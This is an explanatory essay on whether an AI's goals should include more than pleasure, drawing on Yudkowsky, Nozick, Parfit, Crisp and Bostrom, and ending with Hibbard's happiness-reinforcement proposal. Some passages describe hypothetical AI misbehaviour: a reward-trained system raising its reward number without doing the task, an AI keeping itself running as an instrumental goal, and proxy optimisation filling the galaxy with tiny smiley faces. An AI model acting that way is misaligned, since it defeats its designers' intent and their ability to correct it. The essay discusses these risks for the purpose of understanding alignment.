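# Whether an AI's goals should include more than pleasure: success, enjoyment and value loading

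## The question and where it came from

An artificial agent that acts on people's behalf needs some standard for telling better outcomes from worse ones. The simplest candidate is pleasure. On this view, more pleasure is better, more pain is worse, and everything else matters only as a way of getting pleasure or avoiding pain. The opposing view is that a good outcome also contains things like knowledge, achievement and freedom, which can be present or absent whatever anyone feels. The disagreement predates computers. In *Theories of Well-being*, Roger Crisp (2016) finds the first view in Plato's *Protagoras* and names Jeremy Bentham as perhaps its best-known later defender. It became a question about machines around the turn of this century, when a few writers began to ask what goals to give an AI more capable than its makers.

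### A pill for the joy of discovery

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the goals of very capable AI. His essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) recounts a conversation some years earlier with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock had argued in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible, but that he wouldn't voluntarily take them. Stock replied that the pills would be so much more fun that actual science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he would therefore make sure never to take one. By Yudkowsky's account, each man was surprised by the other's attitude.

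They had no factual quarrel. Both accepted what the pill would do and how it would feel, and they differed over whether that was worth having. The pill pulls apart two things that usually arrive together. One is success, an aim being achieved in the world, whether or not anyone feels or knows it. The other is a hedonic state, a feeling that is pleasant or unpleasant, considered only for how it feels. That gives four cases:

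| | A real discovery | No discovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Joy** | A scientist finds something out and delights in it | Someone takes the pill |
| **No joy** | A scientist finds something out and feels nothing | Nothing found, nothing felt |

For a hedonist, only the rows matter, so if the joy is equally strong and lasts equally long, the two cases in each row are equally good for the person. Stock, however, expected more fun from his pill than from science, and a hedonist who accepts his prediction should rank the pill above the discovery. These comparisons cover only the good of the person who might take the pill. Real discoveries also help other people, and a hedonist can give that as much weight as anyone.

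Yudkowsky answered that his moral intuition seems to require "both the objective and subjective component to grant full value". Only the top left cell meets that requirement. He also considered the objective component without the subjective one, imagining a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a closed room where no one ever sees them. He would not value it, and he could think of no lifeless object that he would value as an end. He said less about the scientist who succeeds but feels nothing. "Full value" allows for some value in that case and in the pill, but he never specified how much, which anyone assigning numbers to the cells would need to know.

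Yudkowsky applies the same intuition outside science. He would be disturbed if people retreated into simulated worlds and fell in love with characters who had no inner life, even if those people never found out. He also cares whether people reached a good state through their own efforts or because a hidden manipulator put them there. A commenter under the essay pointed out the resemblance to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experience they like while their real lives stop.

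### The most important thing, or the only thing

The essay criticizes the habit of arguing as if every human desire came down to wanting happiness, for oneself or for others. Yudkowsky concedes that people tend to do things that make them happy, and that lawmakers who ban harmless sexual acts would do better to think only about happiness. But he argues that a consequence of an action need not be the sole reason for it. If he gets a headache while writing and takes an ibuprofen, less pain is one result but perhaps not his main reason, since he can value relief both for its own sake and as a means to something else.

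He then makes a logical point, which he credits to a paper by Sober and Wilson. To reduce all value to happiness, one must show that happiness is the only consequence that counts in any decision. It isn't enough to show that happiness figures in most decisions, or even that it is the most important consequence in every decision.

Suppose the joy of a discovery is worth ten units to someone and the discovery itself is worth one. The joy is then worth far more than the discovery, but the real discovery with its joy still comes to eleven, while a pill that gives only the joy comes to ten. To make them equal, a hedonist has to value the discovery, apart from any joy, at exactly zero. In ordinary life the difference between one and zero rarely shows, because people mostly get the joy by making the discovery. For a machine that could supply the joy separately and with fewer resources, that difference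 would determine which future it brought about.

The same numbers also show a limit to the argument. If the pill is as good as Stock promised and gives twelve units of joy, it beats the real discovery, twelve to eleven, even for somebody who isn't a hedonist. So "happiness is not the only thing" doesn't imply "never take the pill". To justify refusing the pill however much fun it offers, Yudkowsky needs a further premise, either that the discovery has a large weight or that joy without a real object is worth much less than it feels.

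The logical point also doesn't show that hedonists fail to meet the standard, which philosophers who hold the view already accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines value hedonism as the claim that "all and only pleasure is intrinsically valuable", with a corresponding claim for pain. One genuine exception would refute this. Hedonists reply that every supposed exception is either a means to pleasure or the result of failing to imagine the case properly.

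A hedonist who signed himself Toby made the sharpest objection in the comments under the essay. He thought two doctrines were being confused. Psychological hedonism is the claim that people ultimately aim at their own happiness, while hedonism proper is the claim that only happiness makes their lives go better. Toby thought the first was false and the second true, and saw no conflict in that. In his view, someone might fight to avoid the pill and still be better off if it were slipped into their drink.

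He was right that these are separate claims, which limits what the conversation with Stock can prove. Yudkowsky's refusal is good evidence of what Yudkowsky would choose, but whether he ought to choose it is a separate question. The same limit applies to findings about what people want, such as the brain research behind Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 argument.

### What makes a life go well

Philosophers discuss Toby's second claim under the heading of wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes it as what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person". The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) contrasts this with wealth, which is valuable only for what it brings. Most writers follow Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in sorting theories of wellbeing into three families.

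Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself for someone and only pain is bad. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes Parfit's wording, in which the best thing for someone is "what would make his life happiest".

On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are in fact fulfilled. If a woman wanted to discover something, taking the pill leaves that desire unfulfilled, however she feels about it, though it would give her what she wanted if she had only ever wanted the feeling. Parfit used the name "success theory" for the version that counts only desires about one's own life.

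An objective list theory holds that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If knowledge is on the list, someone who makes a discovery without enjoying it still benefits.

Hybrid theories hold that the full good requires both a worthwhile thing and enjoyment of it. Yudkowsky's answer about discovery has this form. But elsewhere in the same essay he says he has many final values, among them art, science, love, freedom and friendship, none reducible to the others, which sounds more like an objective list theory. He was describing his own values and did not need to choose one kind of theory. Hybrid theories also fit awkwardly into Parfit's three categories, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against his classification and for a broader one.

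### Goals for a machine

A theory of wellbeing concerns what is good for someone, while an AI's goals are a fact about how it works. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives survival as an example of an instrumental goal. An AI whose designers attached no final value to its survival would still have reason to keep itself running, because most long-range goals are easier to reach if it still exists.

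Bostrom also argued, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on one island. He called this the orthogonality thesis. If it is right, nobody can rely on a sufficiently clever machine to work out the true theory of wellbeing and act on it.

A utility function is a common way to write goals down. It gives every possible outcome a number, and a higher number means that the agent prefers that outcome. Since actions have uncertain results, the agent weighs each outcome by its probability and takes the action with the highest total:

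EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

Here *a* is an action, *w* is a way the world might turn out, P represents the agent's beliefs, and U represents its goals. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) relies on the separation between P and U, which he traces to David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Suppose one future has a civilisation of varied and mostly happy minds, and another has most matter turned into paperclips. Two agents could agree on every fact about both futures and still rank them in opposite orders, because more knowledge improves P without changing U.

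A hedonist can describe U easily, but programming it is hard. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, takes the case of a programmer who wants U to rate possible worlds in proportion to the happiness they contain. No programming language has "happiness" among its basic terms, and defining it in other human words isn't enough, because the definition must eventually be expressed in terms of arithmetic and the contents of memory registers. Bostrom adds that justice, freedom or self-development would raise similar difficulties.

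*How understanding valence could help make future AIs* suggests that research on valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of experience, could make it much simpler to choose what an AI should maximise and to build that goal into it. The paper also suggests a more modest use for the research. Even if pleasure is not the final goal, a plan that would sharply reduce it is probably bad, and a good measure of pleasure could help detect such plans.

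Value loading is Bostrom's term for getting an artificial agent to have the final goals its designers intend. He was already using it in a footnote to the 2012 paper, which cites earlier notes by Dewey and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's explanation of the term also requires that the AI prefer outcomes that really are good. Designers who intend an AI to have purely hedonistic goals, and load them without error, would succeed in Bostrom's sense but fail in Yudkowsky's if the critics of hedonism are right.

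A discussion attached to *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, divides the work of giving an AI values into deciding what we want, expressing it formally, and making it what motivates the AI. One participant uses "value loading" only for the last of these tasks. The dispute over whether an AI's goals should include more than pleasure is part of the first task, deciding what we want.

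The same guide quotes the critic Ernest Davis, who thought Bostrom had made the problem look too hard. Davis argued that an AI able to manipulate people would need a good grasp of what they consider moral, and he saw no great technical difficulty in then getting it to comply. Experience since then supports his claim about understanding: present-day language models use words like "happiness" competently, though no programmer ever defined them in terms of memory registers. His second step is weaker, because it moves from what a machine understands to what it aims for. Even if a machine understands Bentham and his critics equally well, its designers still have to decide which of them it should follow, or what it should do while they remain unsure.

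The older term "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) describes an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applies the term to systems advanced enough to make real-world plans, and ties it to outward behaviour rather than to any inner make-up, such as a copy of human friendship instincts. He briefly summarised what friendly behaviour would achieve as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". Only the first of these four is about how anyone feels, so pleasure was never the whole goal as he saw it. Yudkowsky later wrote a series of essays on "fun theory", where "fun" covers whatever makes a life worth living. The forum entry *Complexity of Value* describes its subject as the sort of happiness people would most prefer to have, given that many would refuse an electrode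 in the brain's pleasure centre.

### Whose feelings

Whether an AI's goals should include more than pleasure can mean two things, depending on whose pleasure is at issue.

It may mean the pleasure of the people the AI serves. Should the AI aim only to make them feel good, or also for them to know things, achieve things and run their own lives? Bostrom's programmer faces this version of the question, and so does anyone who would hand out Stock's pills.

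Pleasure may also mean the AI's own states. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training machines, the system receives a reward signal, a number that it is trained to increase. Designers send a high number when the system does what they want. They can treat the completed task as success and the number as a report of it, or they can build a machine for which the high number itself is success. The second kind of machine is in something like the position of the scientist with the pill, since it could raise the number without doing the task. It could do this without feeling anything, so the argument doesn't depend on whether any reward signal is pleasant for the system that receives it.

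Answering one version of the question does not settle the other. An AI that feels nothing could have human pleasure as its only goal, while an AI with a rich inner life, if such a thing is possible, could have human achievement as its goal and give no weight to its own enjoyment. The definition of friendly AI by outward behaviour fits both, because it restricts what the machine does, not what it feels.

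A goal can include more than pleasure and still require that somebody experiences something. Yudkowsky thought that pleasure is not enough, but he rejected the claim that feelings are not needed. The two views are easy to confuse. Everything he could think of that he valued involved people and their experiences somewhere. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI that has learned every aspect of a life well lived except that a conscious being has to live it. Although its definition of a good life is 95 per cent complete, the AI may produce none of the value.

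## Philosophical cases for and against pleasure as the only good

Toby objected to Yudkowsky that a man might refuse the discovery pill and still be better off with it. The most famous argument against hedonism faces the same objection because it also relies on a refusal. Philosophers have since argued over whether that refusal is evidence of what is good for a person, and some have revised the argument so that it doesn't depend on anyone refusing.

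### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could give people any experience by stimulating their brains. A customer would float in a tank, unaware of it and believing that he was writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years he would come out for a few minutes or hours to choose his next two years of experiences, with a library of other people's experiences to help him. Nozick argued that the customer needn't refuse for the sake of others, since they could plug in too, and that a few moments of distress beforehand were no reason to refuse a lifetime of bliss.

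He still gave three reasons not to plug in for life. First, people want to do certain things, and sometimes they want the experience only because they want to do them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither kind nor unkind. Third, the machine confines them to a world that people have made, with no contact with any deeper reality.

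Some of these reasons are weaker than others. A brave woman stays brave while she is asleep, and it's unclear why she would stop being brave in the tank. Chess is also a man-made world, and few people think a chess master has wasted his life for that reason. The wish to do things, and not just seem to do them, is harder to dismiss. When Nozick wrote about the machine again in 1989, he mainly emphasized a connection with reality.

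As a series of steps, the argument is:

1. If pleasure were the only good for a person, any machine life with more pleasure than a real life would be better for that person.
2. Some machine lives with more pleasure are not better for the person than a real life with less.
3. Therefore pleasure is not the only good for a person.

The conclusion follows, so a hedonist has to deny the second step. The argument also applies beyond hedonism, since the tank can supply any experience, pleasant or not. In *The limits of well-being*, Shelly Kagan (1992) sorts theories by what they say well-being can depend on: pleasure, mental states in general, or facts that are not mental states. Richard Kraut (2024) limits it to experience. He sees no value in accomplishment apart from experience, and says instead that a *sense* of accomplishment makes a life go well, along with intellectual exploration and feelings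 of loving and being loved. His list includes more than the hedonist's, but the tank could supply everything on it. Anyone who thinks the man in the tank is missing something therefore has to say that he lacks something other than an experience.

Nozick supported the second step by pointing to his readers' unwillingness to plug into the experience machine. Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) replied that this argument uses "matters" in two senses. It may matter to someone whether it rains today, in the sense that her hopes depend on the weather, but it doesn't follow that the rain is part of her wellbeing. The thought experiment shows that people care about more than their feelings, but critics of hedonism need a further premise linking what people care about to what is good for them.

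Silverstein thought no such premise was strong enough. He imagined a world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that almost everyone wants to smoke for the sake of smoking. The smokers get no pleasure from it, neglect the rest of their lives and refuse a cure. If such nearly universal desires determined what is good for people, smoking would be the only good thing in that world.

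He is right that wanting something doesn't prove it good. But the smokers are a problem for desire theories in particular. An objective list theorist can agree that smoking does not benefit them. Nozick later took a view of this kind, holding in 1989 that contact with reality is important whether or not anyone desires it. If so, the second step can rest on a direct comparison of two lives, without appealing to what people want.

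### Two lives that feel the same

In a 2003 workshop draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Roger Crisp made that comparison. He was defending hedonism, but he thought that asking readers whether they would plug in raised needless technical questions. Silverstein quotes some from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, about power failures and sadistic operators. Crisp instead described two lives. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, is kind and witty, runs her own life and enjoys all of it. Q has been in a machine since birth, and it replays P's experiences to her exactly. A hedonist has to rate the two lives as equally good for the people living them, and Crisp admitted that most of us will recoil from that. The philosopher Kieran Setiya likewise describes a victim who doesn't know he has been plugged into the machine, and concludes that the victim's life is not in fact ideal.

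In his essay "Death" (1970), Thomas Nagel considered the related case of a man whose friends betray him and whose acquaintances despise him behind a polite front, though he never suffers from it. Nagel thought this was still a misfortune for the man. He argued that people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because being betrayed is bad, and that hedonists are wrong to say that the unhappiness is what makes betrayal bad.

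Kagan gave the case its usual form, the deceived businessman. Dan Weijers (2017) retells it with two men who both die believing that they had a loving wife, adoring children, a successful business and the respect of their community. One of them was right. The other man's wife was cheating on him, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had stolen so much that the business would soon go bankrupt. From the inside, the two lives were identical. The argument has this form:

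1. If pleasure were the only good for a person, two lives that feel exactly the same would be equally good for the people living them.
2. The two businessmen's lives felt exactly the same.
3. The deceived man's life was worse for him.
4. Therefore pleasure is not the only good for a person.

This case avoids several complaints about the tank. The deceived man has a character, makes choices and acts in the real world, but some of the beliefs on which his happiness depends are false. Nozick used a similar example in 1989 and remarked that such a man takes pleasure in his family's love because he thinks it is real, not merely in thinking that it is.

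Hedonists can accept that something has gone wrong in the businessman's life but deny that it is bad *for him*. Silverstein points out that people judge lives by several standards. A life can be ugly, or fail to develop what is best in human nature, and still be good for the person living it. Kagan himself took this possibility seriously in "Me and My Life" (1994), where he distinguished how well a man's life goes from how well off the man is, so the businessman might be well off even if his life is a failure. In *Phenomenal Well-Being* (2006), Stephen Campbell proposes that hedonism is the right account of how good a life is to experience, but not of wellbeing as a whole.

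The reply is consistent, but it fits badly with what people want for those they love. Nozick observed that few parents would wish their children a life of great satisfaction that depended entirely on lies the children never detected. Such a parent is presumably thinking about what would be good for the child, not worrying that the child's life would lack beauty or fall short of human excellence.

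### The exile who never finds out

Desire theorists say that a person's own desires determine which facts outside his mind can make his life worse. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) begins with a version of this theory that counts every desire, and quickly rejects it. He imagines that he meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wants him to recover, and never hears of him again. If the stranger later recovers, Parfit finds it implausible that this makes his own life go better.

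His success theory therefore counts only desires about one's own life. He imagines being an exile who can't communicate with his children. In one version, an avalanche kills a child. He wanted his children to live, but that desire was about them, so on the success theory his own life is no worse. In another version, he worked hard to be a good parent before he left, but his children's lives later go badly, partly through his mistakes. The education he chose leaves one child unemployable, another has a breakdown, and a third becomes a petty thief. His desire to be a successful parent was about his own life, so on the success theory its failure is bad for him, even though he never learns of it.

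Parfit contrasts this with preference-hedonism, on which only experiences count, and an experience is better for someone the more he wants it while he is having it. The theories differ as follows:

| Event the person never learns of | Preference-hedonism | All desires count | Success theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger he met recovers | No effect | Better for him | No effect |
| An avalanche kills the exile's child | No effect | Worse for him | No effect |
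| The exile's children fail, partly through his mistakes | No effect | Worse for him | Worse for him |
| Others deceive him, which he strongly wanted them not to do | No effect | Worse for him | Worse for him |

The exile example is a weaker argument against hedonism than the businessman example. Parfit uses it mostly to work out what the success theory implies, and a hedonist can agree that the theory has those implications and still reject it. Pity for the children may also influence the reader's judgment that something bad has happened to their father. The theory also has a consequence that some will find hard to accept. Parfit argues that if it makes no difference that the exile never knows, it also makes no difference if he is already dead when his children's lives collapse, since death only guarantees that he will never know.

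The boundary between desires about one's own life and other desires is also hard to maintain. The exile might say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well, which sounds like a desire about his own life. Parfit has to reply that it isn't really one. In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Chris Heathwood gives the example of a fan who wants his team to win, and it does. For many fans this desire is strong and part of who they are, and its fulfilment seems to be a good thing in their lives. A hedonist can count the fan's pleasure in the victory, but the success theory excludes the victory itself because the desire is about the team.

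### Achieving an aim

Another way to decide which desires count is to include only aims, not mere wishes. Parfit wished for the stranger's recovery but did nothing to bring it about, while the exile worked at being a parent.

Simon Keller argued in "Welfare and the Achievement of Goals" (2004) that achieving any goal makes a person better off in one respect, even if the goal is foolish, wicked or harmful to them. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), held that success makes a person better off only if the aim is rational, meaning roughly that the person has good reason to pursue it. Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) analyses an achievement as a difficult process that competently brings about some product. On her account, much of the value lies in the exercise of will and reason that difficulty requires, so climbing a mountain can be worthwhile even if there is nothing useful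 at the top.

The standard objection is that some aims aren't worth achieving. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could make important advances in applied mathematics but prefers to count grass. Parfit adds a man whose greatest wish is to cause as much pain as he can without being detected. If achieving one's aims were the whole of wellbeing, each of these men could be living the best life open to him. Keller can reply that the success is good for them in one respect but that other things outweigh it. Scanlon can say that they have no good reason for such aims, but then he needs a view about which aims are worth having, which is what an objective list was meant to provide.

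Success can also be unwelcome. Someone may train for ten years to be a surgeon, qualify, and find that he hates operating. Parfit imagines injecting a person with a drug that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. From then on the person wakes each morning with an intense desire for another dose, and always has one to hand. A theory that adds up fulfilled desires implies that Parfit has greatly benefited him. Parfit would instead count only "global" desires, which concern a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. Heathwood doubts the example because, on the account of pleasure that Parfit uses, an experience is pleasant if someone wants it while having it. The injections would therefore be pleasant, and a harmless daily pleasure with a guaranteed supply seems more like morning coffee than addiction.

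Crisp has more general doubts about accomplishment. He suggests that hunter-gatherers who achieved more probably received more food and esteem, which would explain why people prize achievement whether or not it is good in itself. He also invites the reader to take a God's-eye view: "What is writing *War and Peace* compared to creating the universe?" And he asks why it should matter who brings about a good result, as long as it happens.

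The argument from the God's-eye view proves too much. Some being might feel pleasures a million times stronger than ours, but that would be no reason to think human pleasures worthless. The question of who produces the result isn't decisive either, because any theory of wellbeing depends on whose life something belongs to. Even a hedonist doesn't think one person's headache is bad for somebody else. The suggestion about hunter-gatherers is more serious, because hedonists can extend it to our whole attachment to reality.

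### Attachment to reality as a useful habit

Silverstein develops the idea from work by Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. People come to want whatever has made them happy, and eventually want it for its own sake. A student who takes up philosophy because it is fun may continue for some time after it stops being fun. Silverstein adds Henry Sidgwick's "paradox of hedonism", the observation that people who pursue only their own happiness tend not to get it. Over a lifetime, experience strengthens desires for things like friendship and weakens the desire to pursue happiness alone. People also learn that deception nearly always ends in suffering, so they come to want the truth for its own sake. This habit serves them well in the real world, and it leads them to recoil from the experience machine even though the machine is a rare case in which the habit leads away from happiness.

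This gives hedonists a way to explain the intuition without accepting that it is true. If people would recoil from the machine whether or not pleasure were the only good, their reaction is weak evidence either way.

Silverstein goes further, claiming that all our desires point towards happiness and that the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good for us in itself. But he concedes in a footnote that happiness may be only a large part of where our desires come from, and his conclusion needs it to be the source of all of them. His argument also confuses where a desire came from with what is good about its object. A woman may have become an astronomer because her father praised her for it, but it doesn't follow that praise is the only valuable thing about astronomy. Crisp admits that pleasure has a natural history too, but he thinks its standing is safer because all human beings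 have always sought it, while some cultures have cared much less about individual achievement. Popularity across cultures is some evidence of value, but most cultures have also prized friendship and disliked betrayal.

Silverstein also quotes R. M. Hare's warning that ordinary intuitions are no guide to highly unusual cases. This weakens the tank example much more than the businessman example, since people are familiar with infidelity and false friends. But the habit argument applies fully to the businessman, because if that argument is right, we should expect people to dislike deception.

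Sharon Hewitt Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, makes a different objection to the setup. Telling readers to assume that the machine works perfectly may not remove their practical worries, because such instructions don't always change intuitions. She suggests that readers may feel less negative about the machine if a writer gives concrete details that would make the worries irrelevant, a claim that surveys can test.

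In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer lean towards hedonism, though Singer had long defended preference utilitarianism. They think a bias towards the life one already has may explain part of people's reluctance to plug into the experience machine. They also cite Neil Sinhababu's argument that disagreement about value is so deep and widespread that most ways of forming beliefs about it must be unreliable. Sinhababu makes an exception for introspection, because he thinks people who attend to their own pleasure can tell that it is good as directly as they can tell that lemon yellow is bright.

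Perhaps people can recognize that pleasure is good by attending to it, but they can't learn this way whether friendship or knowledge is also good. To conclude that pleasure is the only good, Sinhababu has to reject every other source of belief about value as untrustworthy. A critic who finds it obvious that the businessman's life went badly has little reason to accept that.

### Haydn and the oyster

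Other cases against hedonism involve no deception. In one by Crisp, a soul in heaven is waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers it either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, which is cheerful, successful and 77 years long, or the life of an oyster, which has only mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. The oyster's life can last as long as the soul likes. If wellbeing is a total of pleasure, the oyster's life must be better than Haydn's if it is long enough.

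Crisp answered in 2003 that pleasures differ in quality as well as in intensity and length. A reader who loves the wit and syntax of *Pride and Prejudice* may find that no amount of cold lemonade could give her as much enjoyment. He then gave a stronger version of the objection, in which the angel alters the soul so that it would desire the oyster's pleasures much more strongly than Haydn's. Crisp thought the hedonist has to accept that the oyster's life is better in that case. His later work also makes the original case harder for the hedonist. In *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, Crisp and Kringelbach (2017) argue that the pleasure in lemonade and the pleasure in music are much the same feeling, which leaves little basis for saying that no amount of the first could equal the second.

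Accepting the result is less absurd than it sounds. Heathwood describes a series of lives, each twice as long as the one before and about 95 per cent as good at each moment. Each step looks like a clear improvement and multiplies the total good by 1.9. After sixty steps, each moment is less than a twentieth as good as in the first life. So either one of the steps wasn't an improvement, or the long drab life is better than the short splendid one. The argument applies to any good that adds up over time, not just pleasure. Similar arithmetic leads to hedonium, with matter and energy in place of years.

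Nozick also questioned whether the total happiness in a life is all that matters. He imagined graphing happiness over two lives, one rising and one falling, with the same area under each line and so the same total. He thought most people would prefer the rising life and would give up a little total happiness to get it. A hedonist can reply that improvement is usually pleasant to live through, but the area under the line already includes that pleasure.

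### Discounting false pleasures

Fred Feldman tried to keep hedonism and still say that the deceived businessman was worse off. In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004) he treats pleasure as an attitude, that of being pleased about something, and not as a sensation. This lets him ask whether the thing that someone is pleased about is true. On one of the versions he sets out, pleasure in something false is worth less than equal pleasure in something true:

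value = Σ (intensity × duration × *t*)

Here *t* is 1 when the object of the pleasure is true and some smaller number when it is false. Suppose each businessman has 100 units of pleasure in his life, and 60 of them are pleasure in the love and respect of other people. If *t* is one half for falsehoods, the man who was right scores 100 and the deceived man scores 40 + 30 = 70. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

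Heathwood notes that it is disputed whether this is still hedonism. Crisp's two-part definition in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* helps to settle the question. He defines hedonism as the view that pleasure is the only thing good for any being, and that only its pleasantness makes it good. Feldman's version satisfies the first part, because a life without pleasure scores zero however much truth it contains. It fails the second, because two equally pleasant experiences can differ in value, so it is not a purely hedonic standard. Someone who observed everything the two men felt still couldn't score their lives without finding out about the wife and the business partner. Silverstein rejected Wendy Donner's similar proposal, that authentic pleasures are better in quality than illusory ones, because it blurs the line between experience and external fact on which hedonism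 depends.

Feldman's adjustment also covers fewer cases than the success theory. The discount applies if the exile takes pleasure in having been a good father. But if he only worries about his children, he has no false pleasure to discount, so on Feldman's view their failure does not make his life worse.

The hedonist's account of pleasure also affects this dispute. In his 2003 draft Crisp took a pleasure to be any experience that the subject wants because of how it feels. But if wanting an experience can make it good for someone, why can't wanting a friendship make the friendship good for her? Crisp raised this question himself and answered that only experiences qualify, which is the very point critics deny. His published *Hedonism reconsidered* (2006) instead defends the older view that enjoyment has a special feeling tone. On that view a pleasure's goodness doesn't depend on desire, so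 the question doesn't arise.

### Does unenjoyed success count for nothing?

Crisp also offers a case that favors hedonism. R lives as P does, writing a great novel and making discoveries, but without any enjoyment or suffering. She may act from duty, or from thoughts about what is objectively good. Many people hesitate to say that her life has any value to her. Parfit describes how hedonists have argued from this kind of case that, since nothing of value remains without the enjoyment, the value must have been in the enjoyment.

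Parfit answers that the value of a whole may not be the sum of the values of its parts, so even if nothing is good without pleasure, pleasure need not be the only good. On the hybrid view he sketches, pleasure in many kinds of object has no value, and neither does knowledge or love without any pleasure. The good is to have things like knowledge and love and to take pleasure in them. Kagan developed a view of this type in "Well-Being as Enjoying the Good" (2009), where a person is well off to the extent that she enjoys things that are in fact good.

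A simple formula separates the options. Let *E* be how much someone enjoys a thing and *G* how good the thing is apart from the enjoyment:

wellbeing = *a*·*E* + *b*·*G* + *c*·*E*·*G*

For a hedonist, only *a* is above zero. On an objective list that includes pleasure as one item, *a* and *b* are both above zero. A strict hybrid theorist allows only *c* to be above zero. Crisp objects that if appreciating a novel can add value alongside enjoyment, it should also be able to add value without enjoyment. This doesn't follow, because in the formula *c* can be positive while *b* is zero.

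The strict hybrid has trouble with pleasures that have no worthy object. A warm bath seems good for a tired person even if it involves nothing admirable, which suggests that *a* is above zero. Pain makes the problem worse. A hybrid theorist who treats harm the same way has to say that pain is bad for someone only when it is pain at something bad, but a headache is bad even though it isn't about anything.

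The value of success without enjoyment is harder to judge. R's case removes both enjoyment and caring, because a person who feels nothing about her work may also not care about it. If she does care, the verdict is less clear. A depressed researcher might want for years to make a vaccine, make it, and feel flat. It seems odd to say that she would have been no worse off if she had failed. Parfit takes a real example from James Griffin. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. Freud's preference doesn't prove that he was right about his own good, but many people would hesitate to call it a mistake.

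Parfit's wording leaves room for such cases. When he states the hybrid view in full, he requires that people strongly *want* the knowledge and love they have, and Freud strongly wanted to think. The exile raises a different problem for the strict view. If success without enjoyment counts for nothing, an exile who never takes any pleasure in being a parent is no better off if his children flourish because of him than if they fail because of him. A reader can't accept that and also accept the success theory's claim that his failure as a parent makes his life worse. It is safer to claim that unenjoyed success is worth much less than enjoyed success, since nobody has shown that it is worth nothing.

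### From a person's good to an AI's goal

The cases against hedonism show at most that pleasure is not the only good for a person. Even that conclusion depends on judgements about the businessman and Q that hedonists can partly explain away. Crisp claimed only that hedonism was a reasonable view.

If the critics are right, an AI's designers still don't know how much weight to give anything other than pleasure. Nozick wondered how anyone could estimate percentages on such a question. He called happiness "only a small part of the interesting story", judging by how little it figured in his own reflections, but that gives designers no number to use. Even a complete theory of what is good for each person wouldn't settle what anyone should bring about. It leaves out how to divide good things between people, and what to do when someone understands the experience machine and wants to go in. Even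 if an AI were right that this person would be better off outside, it might have no right to keep them there.

Adding success to the list of goods also leaves open whether people must achieve their aims themselves. Besides the experience machine, Nozick imagined a "result machine", which brings about in the world whatever results its user would have produced, such as a finished novel or a cure for a disease. These results are real, so the machine would satisfy a goal that counted only whether people's aims came true. Nozick found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us".

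## What a machine told to maximise pleasure would do

Nozick's result machine gives its user whatever he would have achieved. Writers on AI have more often imagined a machine that is much more capable than people, and its only goal is to make them happy. Most of their arguments about it began with a 2001 proposal and a long dispute over what was wrong with it.

### Training a machine to love people

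Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed using human happiness to shape what machines learn to do in a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He thought that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would fail because they are ambiguous and a very clever machine could look for loopholes as a lawyer does. Under his proposal, engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had just done and unhappiness discouraged it. The machines could also learn to predict future happiness and use those predictions as reinforcement too.

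Hibbard warned against reducing everyone's happiness to one number. If three people score 9, 9 and 3, their average happiness is 7, and a machine told to maximise that average would come closer to its goal if the third person died, because the average would rise to 9. He preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it. He also wanted the machines to have no interests of their own.

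Under this scheme the machine detects happiness only through a trained recogniser that responds to faces and voices. Its working goal is therefore a proxy, a measurable substitute that can diverge from the real goal when a system optimises hard for the substitute.

### Tiny smiling faces

Yudkowsky used the column as an example of failure in a chapter he circulated in draft in 2006 and published in 2008 in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If it did, a powerful enough AI might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

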